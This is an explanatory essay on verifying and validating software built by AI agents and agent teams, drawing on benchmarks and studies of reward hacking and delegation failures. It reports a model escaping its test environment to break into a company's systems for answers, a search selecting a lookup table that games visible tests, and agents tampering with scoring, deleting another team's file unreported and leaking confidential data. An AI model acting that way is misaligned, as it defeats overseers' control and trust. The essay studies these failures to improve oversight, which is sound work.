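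Validation takes place mainly in the outer loop, but evidence from use can arrive too late. In July 2026 an OpenAI model being tested on cybersecurity tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the tasks. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want to treat software as if an attacker might have tampered with it. Before anyone runs it, they want it isolated and given minimal access rights, with a way to undo changes.

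### Whether anyone can certify that the gaps are closed

Krentsel and colleagues claim that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. Certifying that the requirement gap is closed would mean showing that R permits exactly the behaviour stakeholders would accept in every relevant situation. People cannot list all those situations, and often recognise what they want only when they see it. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure refund. A program trained to predict the manager's judgements might match every past decision and still get the next one wrong.

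The argument about the model gap is simpler. If engineers write a fuller description of the world to check that W has left nothing out, that description is also a set of assumptions they have to check. They could test in the real environment instead, but they would see only the conditions that happened to occur, and some, such as a large outage, are too costly or dangerous to stage. The world may also change after the test.

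The paper allows an exception for bounded problems, such as an 8-bit adder. Suppose its users need only that, for any two whole numbers *x* and *y* from 0 to 255, the circuit outputs (*x* + *y*) mod 256, so that 250 and 10 give 4. R can state this exactly. W can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the rules of Boolean logic, and a tester could try every pair. This closes both gaps, but only for this property. Users who also care about speed, power consumption or heat need a longer R and W, with new gaps.

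The adder's requirement gap closes because the paper stipulates what the users need, so nobody had to find it out. Anyone who buys a real adder also wants it to work on a hot day, so the exception covers narrow claims about a product and rarely the whole product.

The general argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest, because a gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be tiny or harmless. Engineers usually need good evidence that failures will be rare and the damage limited, rather than proof that nothing can go wrong. Krentsel and colleagues accept this when they recommend matching the effort to the risk. Their argument is a good reason not to release important software based on a test report or a proof alone, but a team can't use it to work out how much observation in use would be enough. It also applies equally to software written by people, so any reason for treating agents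 differently has to come from how they search.

### Why optimization makes a passing score less informative

Repeated attempts change which product the developers end up with, but not R or W. A programmer who writes a single key-value store is unlikely to write one that works only on the benchmark's data, so a pass is fairly good evidence that the store works. But a search for the highest score compares many candidates, and one that exploits a flaw in the test can outscore all those that don't.

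Suppose one attempt in 100 contains an exploit that passes the tests and outscores every legitimate design. The chance of finding an exploit is 1% after a single attempt, about 40% after 50 and over 99% after 500. The search keeps the highest-scoring attempt, so once it finds an exploit, it keeps it. Real agents may find one sooner, since they can learn more about what the evaluator rewards from each score and error message.

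Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, observed a search doing this. The task was to write a C compiler. At one point the agent had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the tests it could see and 43% of a hidden set. It also produced a 2,900-line table of ready-made answers to the visible tests, obtained by running those tests through an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it compared only visible scores.

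The effect can grow as the search gets longer. In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100.

Optimization can also produce real improvements. Jitskit's stores beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications tried, by up to 4.6 times, mainly by combining known techniques in new ways. But the benchmark lasted 30 seconds, and the designs suited a store that would run for about that long. None reclaimed space from old data, and several would eventually hit a fixed limit and shut down. One dropped writes in a situation that, according to a comment in its code, "should be extremely rare".

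### Adding reviewers

A second agent reviewing the seed store might catch the trick. Krentsel and colleagues expect extra reviewers to find ordinary defects and some suspicious optimizations, but they doubt that reviewers who all work from the same requirements, assumptions and tests will notice what these leave out.

If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. But if they miss it because their shared document does not mention it, all five may miss it almost as often as a single reviewer would.

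Jitskit's record is more mixed. Ten audits of one store's code missed a fault that occasionally returned a mix of old and new bytes. A test found it in three of 675 million reads. But an auditing agent working from the same cards as the agent that wrote the code caught the shortcut with the packed integers. It got new evidence by rerunning the tests with the keys scrambled. The person who caught the seed store probably had no better documents, but knew what a database is for and found a sixfold gain hard to believe. A reviewer can therefore give a useful second opinion by bringing new data or outside knowledge.

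### Obeying a flawed test

With the seed store, the agent exploited a test that was too weak. An agent can also go wrong by following a bad test faithfully. In *Rebuild Dossier*, Fawcett (2026) had agents rebuild existing web applications, with tests based on how the originals behaved. In two of the applications, a test included an artifact of how someone had measured the original, and an agent that followed its instructions built the artifact into the new version.

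Suppose, for example, that a technician records the old vaccine alarm's log while its clock is an hour fast and turns the recording into a test for the new alarm. The new alarm will pass only if its clock is also an hour fast, so a programmer who follows the test will reproduce the error.

A more honest agent would not have written the seed store, but honesty would not fix the alarm's test. The agent may have no way of knowing that the time is wrong, and hidden tests made from the same recording would repeat the error. An exploited test needs to be made stricter, but the alarm's test has to be corrected by someone who knows what the original was for.

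Fawcett also compared two agents that were supposed to build their application one test at a time. The one that followed this rule failed a test that Fawcett had held back, and the one that broke it passed every test. Corrections published in October 2026 show that the original report had swapped the two conditions and that the tool's automatic enforcement of one of its rules had never worked. The comparison shows that a disciplined process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a passing score, but because each agent was run only once, it doesn't show how often the two differ.

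Even the held-back tests were not fully secret. When one failed, the error message could reveal the expected answer, and agents could rerun the test. Keeping a test hidden requires preventing agents from running it.

### How often agents pass without doing the job

SpecBench measures the difference between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agent receives a full specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

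Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was generally larger for bigger programs, though size alone predicted it poorly. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

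Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for gaming a score, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately and failed together, which can happen when an agent is trying its best at a hard task. Krentsel and colleagues would not use the term here, because they reserve it for products that benefit from a requirement gap or a model gap. The hidden tests add no requirements, so SpecBench measures the evaluation gap and is relevant to verification. It doesn't measure whether anyone would want the programs. Its results come from older models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

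*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer models. It measures cheating directly, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

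An average over scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4%, which looks reassuring unless that scenario resembles the user's own work.

Gray Swan measures how agents behave, while SpecBench measures the programs agents produce. A low cheating rate mainly helps verification, because it makes a passing test better evidence that P meets S. An agent that never cheats can still build an alarm with the wrong time. The deleted file comes closer to validation, since the other team needed it whether or not the instructions mentioned it. But Gray Swan's researchers decided what counted as cheating, and there was no real team to disagree with them.

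Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Developers who give an agent a fixed set of tests as its only standard are telling it much the same thing.

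## Teams of AI subagents: checking the parts and checking the whole

When a task is too large for one AI agent, developers can give it to a team of agents. One agent, the *orchestrator*, divides the task and assigns the parts to the others, called *subagents*. The orchestrator writes each subagent a *brief*, which serves as its specification. An AI therefore writes many of the specifications as well as the code, and a need can be lost before any subagent starts work, as the height limit was lost before it reached the Mars Polar Lander's programmers.

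Briefs suit the way agents currently work. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The drawback of a brief is that the subagent may know nothing else about the task.

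### From a request to an assembled result

Suppose a pharmacist looks after a ward's two vaccine refrigerators and sends an orchestrator this request:

> Every Monday at seven, email me a list of the vaccine batches we have to throw away because they got too warm or froze. Tell me if any temperature readings are missing.

The orchestrator plans a program with three parts and writes a brief for each:

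1. Combine the two refrigerators' temperature logs into one table. Both logs are in degrees Celsius. Skip empty rows.
2. From the table and the stock list, find every batch that was above 8 °C for more than ten minutes or below 0 °C at any time.
3. At 07:00 every Monday, email the resulting list to the pharmacist.

These documents and their checks fit on a V-model.

| Level | Left arm | Right arm |
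|---|---|---|
| Need | N: no patient receives a spoiled dose | Validation: the pharmacist uses the emails in her work |
| Request | R: her message | Final check: compare the assembled program with her message |
| Plan | S: the orchestrator's description of the whole program | System verification: run the assembled program on test logs |
| Parts | The briefs, S₁, S₂ and S₃ | Verification: check each subagent's output against its brief |

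If each output meets its brief, the request comes true provided that

S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ W ⊨ R

where W covers everything the orchestrator assumed about the logs, the stock list and the ward. Checking this line before the subagents start is requirements validation. The final check against the message is still verification, because the message is a document. Validation requires the pharmacist's own judgement of the result.

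In this example the line does not hold, because no brief covers the pharmacist's last sentence. Suppose a sensor's battery dies on Friday evening and the refrigerator breaks down on Saturday. The first part of the program skips the empty rows, the second finds no warm readings, and the third sends an email listing nothing to throw away. All three parts meet their briefs. The instruction to skip empty rows looks sensible until someone considers what the other parts do with the table. A reviewer who tried to match every phrase of the request to a brief would find the omission in a few minutes.

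The same comparison can't reveal a mistake in the request. Suppose the nurses give the first Monday doses at half past six. An email at seven is what the pharmacist asked for, but it comes too late for the first patients. She might realise this in the first week of use, or sooner if someone shows her a sample email before the subagents start and asks what she will do when it arrives.

### A subagent that meets a wrong brief

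The first subagent opens the logs and finds that the second refrigerator's readings all lie between 37 and 45. As Celsius temperatures these would be absurd for a working refrigerator, but as Fahrenheit they are normal, about 3 to 7 °C. The brief's statement that both logs are in Celsius is almost certainly false. The subagent could respond in three ways:

- It could follow the brief. The table would then show a refrigerator at blood heat, and the email would tell the pharmacist to throw away everything in it. The output would still pass verification against the brief.
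- It could convert the readings without telling anyone. The first email would be correct, but the false statement would remain in the brief and perhaps in others. If a technician later switched the logger to Celsius, the program would turn a healthy 5 °C into −15 °C and list every batch as frozen.
- It could stop and report the readings to the orchestrator, which could ask the pharmacist or look up the logger's settings, then correct every brief that relies on the statement.

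Only the last response repairs W. It costs some time, and an orchestrator that penalises subagents for unfinished work will discourage it.

The orchestrator also has to recognise what kind of error has occurred. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that sorts failures into three types. A *local* error is a subagent's own mistake with correct inputs, so the system lets it retry with feedback. An *upstream* error comes from an earlier agent's output, so the system reruns that agent first. A *structural* error is a flaw in how the system divided the task, such as a wrong description of an input, so the system rebuilds that part of the plan. The Fahrenheit log is a structural error. If the orchestrator treated it as local, it would send the brief back to the subagent, which could follow it perfectly every time without fixing the error.

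Meta-Agent also checks each agent before running it. It confirms that the agent's code is well formed, and a verifier model simulates the agent on representative inputs to see whether its behaviour matches its specification. Xu and Tai report higher success rates than other multi-agent systems achieve. But this check compares an agent with its brief, and a verifier that relies on the brief will probably choose sample readings in Celsius. It would need a real log to find the problem, and the pharmacist's original message to find that nobody was handling missing readings.

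### An illustrative calculation

Losses add up when a request passes through several documents. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

In a simple example, a request contains twelve needs. At each *hand-over*, one agent rewrites its instructions for the next, and each need has a 97% chance of surviving, independently of the others. Verification is perfect, so every subagent delivers exactly what its brief requires. The chance that all twelve needs survive one hand-over is 0.97¹², or about 69%. With three hand-overs, for example from the request to a plan, from the plan to team leaders' briefs, and from those to subagents' briefs, it falls to 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. The requester therefore fails to get everything in the request about two times in three, even though every subagent's work passes verification.

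If a final check compares the assembled result with the original request and recovers 80% of the lost needs, the chance that all twelve needs are met rises to about 81%. Without the check, each need has a probability of 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%, of being lost over three hand-overs. The check reduces that to about 1.7%.

| | One hand-over | Three hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| No final check | 69% | 33% |
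| Final check recovers 80% of lost needs | 93% | 81% |

The orchestrator can also pass the original request down with every brief. In the best case, each subagent then reads the requester's own words, and each need is interpreted once instead of three times. That would move the team from the right-hand column of the table to the left. For example, the subagent handling the refrigerator logs would see that the pharmacist wants to know about missing readings, and could object to skipping them.

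Giving every subagent the whole request has drawbacks. A subagent may start doing other subagents' work, or may resolve a conflict between the request and its brief in its own way. Some requests contain information that not every subagent should have. If the request contains an ambiguous sentence, subagents running the same model may well misread it in the same way.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that needs are lost independently. An orchestrator that overlooks a paragraph loses all the needs in it together. If the twelve needs were always kept or lost as a group, all of them would survive three hand-overs about 91% of the time (0.97³ ≈ 0.91). The average loss would still be about one need per request, but about 9% of requests would lose all twelve, instead of many requests losing one or two.

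Dependence between the losses and the final check does more harm. Needs that the requester mentioned only in passing or took for granted are easy to lose, and they are probably also easy for the checker to miss. If the check recovers 40% of the lost needs instead of 80%, the 81% falls to 52%.

A single survival rate is also unrealistic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's consistency over repeated runs and its response to reworded instructions as separate from its average success. Across 15 models released over about two years, they found large gains in capability but only small gains in reliability. A brief rewords part of a request, so two briefs that mean the same thing to a person may produce different results.

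### Needs that real agents lost

No study has measured a rate that could replace the 97%, but there is good evidence that needs get lost when agents delegate work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked together on behalf of different people or organisations. The agents used 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. When they delegated work, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the limits their own side had set, such as a maximum price or a required approval.

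The agents were also poor at correcting each other. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Some agents noticed a contradiction but did nothing useful with it. For example, a shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim that it would restock in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse record showing units available, but abandoned the purchase anyway. If the refrigerator team behaved like this, the statement about Celsius could pass through several agents without any of them checking it against the log.

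These agents had private documents and sometimes opposing interests, whereas subagents under one orchestrator normally share a goal. The researchers relied partly on AI to label the runs, and they present their results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often. Their findings on delegation probably apply to ordinary teams too, since a price limit can be left out of a brief even when no one benefits.

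An older study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), covers teams with a shared goal. It uses seven systems for running agent teams to build MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous AI needs human judgement at certain points, reports that the study's collection contains 1,642 recorded runs. The paper also matches the three groups to the specifications given to each agent, the hand-overs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result.

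In one of MAST's examples, a team of agents wrote a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Compiling is a weak test, and anyone who asks for a chess program expects it to follow the rules, even if they don't list them. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the high-level objective to one system, task success rose by 15.6 percentage points. This is the best evidence that a check like the final one in the calculation works in practice. The models in the study are now old, so its failure rates are out of date, but in the 2026 runs agents still lost instructions at hand-overs and accepted claims without checking them.

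### Sion and April's experiment

A team can assign the checking to a separate subagent. Sion and April (2026) tested how much this helps in *Who Verifies the Builder?* They used three small Python services, one for storing documents and taking payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending out equipment. Each had a specification with ten requirements. They wrote the first specification themselves and had two AI models from other companies write the rest.

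The experiment went as follows:

1. A builder agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and a few visible tests. It wrote the program and its own tests, and revised both until everything passed.
2. A verifier agent running the same model started in a *fresh context*, meaning that it had not seen the builder's conversation or tests. It wrote tests from the specification alone.
3. The verifier then read the program and added more tests.
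4. A second verifier, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did the same work separately.

Sion and April repeated this five times for each service. They ran each set of tests against 46 seeded faults, which are small, deliberate changes to a correct version of a service. The visible tests missed all of them, and a hidden set of tests caught them all.

| Author of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
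|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Verifier with the same model | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Verifier from another provider | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

A fresh context did help, but only on a few faults. The same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. The fresh context made no difference on the equipment service.

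In all 15 runs, the builder's program passed all the hidden tests. The experiment therefore shows gaps in the builder's tests, not that a verifier protects users from a builder's bad code. In the payment service, for example, a customer who retries a payment must not pay twice. The builder correctly linked the record of the first attempt to the customer instead of the login session, but it never tested this. If a later programmer linked the record to the session, a customer who logged out and tried again could pay twice, and the builder's tests would still pass. Across ten cases of this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests caught none and the same-model verifier's tests caught six.

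These results concern verification, specifically the evaluation gap. They don't show how often independent checking would stop a faulty program from reaching users, because there were no faulty programs.

The result for the other provider's model is harder to interpret. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests in this setting. It also used about 70,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier. The experiment shows that a verifier from a different provider doesn't always check better, but it doesn't rule out that using different models can help.

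### Questions and false alarms

The verifiers also raised questions about the specifications. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments. The same-model verifier asked in all five runs whether an empty payment key was valid, and in three runs how to ignore capitalization for letters outside the basic English alphabet. The builder and the other provider's verifier never raised either question. Neither did a Claude verifier that saw the program from the start, perhaps because the code already contained answers, which made the questions easier to miss.

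These questions help validate the requirements because they reveal where the specification does not settle what people want. The verifier can't settle them either. No agent asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which Sion and April use as their example of an open question. The people storing documents would probably care about that question most.

The extra tests caused false alarms, with 0.7% of the same-model verifier's tests rejecting correct behaviour. A release rule that blocks a program after any failed test magnifies this small error rate. If there are 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one blocks a correct program.

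In the experiment the rule did much worse at first, blocking 14 of the 15 correct programs. Most of the trouble came from the harness, the software that ran the tests, which called every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore failed on any program, including the correct reference version. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. After they ran those tests properly, the rule still blocked eight programs, and the verifier's advantage in detecting faults grew slightly.

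A builder exposed the defect by telling the verifier that the tests were failing because the harness had called them without arguments. It left its program unchanged. A more obedient builder might have altered correct code to satisfy a broken test. Sion and April conclude that people should see which tests the builder disputes and why, because "block" alone doesn't give them the information they need to resolve the dispute.

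The experiment included no validation in the sense of testing with users. No one booked a room or borrowed equipment, and the specifications did not come from real customers. Sion and April propose that, before the builder starts, a person approve a "Verification Contract" that lists what the team must demonstrate for each requirement and any open questions. The study gave the verifiers the specification directly, so it did not test whether people could use such a contract well.

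### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic has published accounts of its own agent teams. They contain useful detail, but Anthropic sells the models and chose what to report.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team that reproduced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. People gave the team 60 formal statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, and 47 results from an earlier proof. Helpers had instructions to check with the lead if a task was unclear. When an agent submitted a proof to the shared project, a grader checked it with Lean.

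The theorem suited this method unusually well. Lean checks each part and how the parts combine, because the final proof is valid only if the earlier results support it. In effect, Lean verifies the step S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ⊨ R. The orchestrator in the refrigerator example has no equivalent check. Its three programs can run together without an error message and still not do what the pharmacist needs.

Even here, the agents needed a record of how the parts related to the whole. In Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. The company fixed this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements derived from it, a form of traceability. The later team of 1,000 used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

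### How the Claude Code team checks its code

Ordinary software is closer to the pharmacist's case. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Anthropic's coding agent. In internal tests on producing structured files, adding a separate grader with a written list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

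Osmani recommends *end-to-end* tests above all others. These follow a complete task as a user would perform it, such as putting an item in a cart, paying and reaching the confirmation page. Unit tests can pass while the feature as a whole is broken. For the refrigerator program, an end-to-end test would supply a week of logs and check the resulting email. It would reveal the omission about missing readings if the tester included a gap in the logs. A tester working from the pharmacist's message is much more likely to include a gap than one working from the briefs.

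The team also uses *property* tests, which generate thousands of inputs to look for violations of a rule, such as "a bank balance must never be negative". *Differential* tests run an old and a new system on the same inputs and compare the results. They are useful when the old system's behaviour is the requirement, but they preserve its mistakes, as with the vaccine alarm's fast clock, unless someone lists the changes that users want. All these tests are verification. An end-to-end test most resembles validation, but a programmer or an agent still decides what the imaginary user wants.

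Code that passes the tests then goes through several reviews, which an outside developer, paddo (2026), summarises in the critique *Claude Reviewing Claude*. A subagent in a fresh context reads the change. Other agents search for bugs in parallel, and another group votes on each finding before the system reports it. The code also gets a separate security review, and a classifier sorts changes by risk. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

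That is a good result, but the share can mislead. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reversals rose by 20%. Reversals are also an incomplete measure of validation, because they include only changes that someone found harmful enough to undo, and not features that work perfectly but serve no purpose.

paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In his own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. This seems to contradict Sion and April, but the two results answer different questions. His figure shows what another review added to real code with real bugs, while theirs compares two verifiers that each wrote tests for programs that were already correct. He reports no comparison in which a fresh copy of Claude reviewed the same 51 changes again,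 so some of the 29 bugs may have needed only a second look. A team with enough money could run that comparison on its own code, with people confirming which reported bugs are real.

### When the requester is itself an AI

In a team, the requester is usually an AI. The orchestrator requests an output from a subagent, and may itself have received its task from another company's agent. An AI requester can do part of what a human customer does. The subagent that looks for spoiled batches can try the combined table on real logs and report that it can't use the format. This is better evidence than comparing the table with the brief, because it comes from using the table.

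But the table is for the pharmacist, and the orchestrator knows what she needs only from her message. It can't approve the email's timing on her behalf, however carefully it reviews the program, because it doesn't know when the nurses start. Someone has to trace the requests back to a person who has the need or works where it arises. Here that includes the nurses, whom the pharmacist may also have forgotten to ask.

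Agreement between two AI agents does not show that each has served its own side well. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a customer's agent and a vendor's agent negotiated compensation for poor service. They filed matching records of a $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored four out of ten because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent separately, against the instructions of the person or organisation it serves. The vendor would need to see the conversation to know that its agent had harmed it.

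People can't read everything a thousand agents produce. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, writes that a human still owns what ships but now reviews evidence as well as code. In the refrigerator example, the pharmacist would need to see only a few things:

- her request beside the plan, with a link from each need to the brief that covers it and a warning where there is none
- the assumptions about her ward and equipment, such as the units in the logs
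- any questions or objections from the subagents that the orchestrator could not resolve with evidence
- sample emails, including one for a week with missing readings, and then the real emails in use

Sion and April likewise leave people to decide whether the specification captures the need and whether to accept the risks that the tests did not cover. If the builder made either decision, it would be certifying its own work. The amount people have to review grows with the number of requirements and risks, so a very long program doesn't necessarily require a very long review.

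It is less clear how much time people should spend on this. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team aims for the least human review time that does not increase reversals or incidents. This is a sensible way to use scarce attention if failures come to light quickly, as crashes in a coding tool usually do. But a vaccine that has lost its strength looks like any other dose, so the ward might give spoiled doses for months without an incident report.

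Feedback also has to reach someone who can change the system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes this point about whole systems, whose parts can all work as designed and still cause an accident together. A nurse who notices that the email always arrives after the first doses may not know that an AI team wrote the program, or whom to tell. If the email includes the pharmacist's name and an address for reporting problems, the nurse can report the timing, and the pharmacist can ask the orchestrator to have the email sent earlier.
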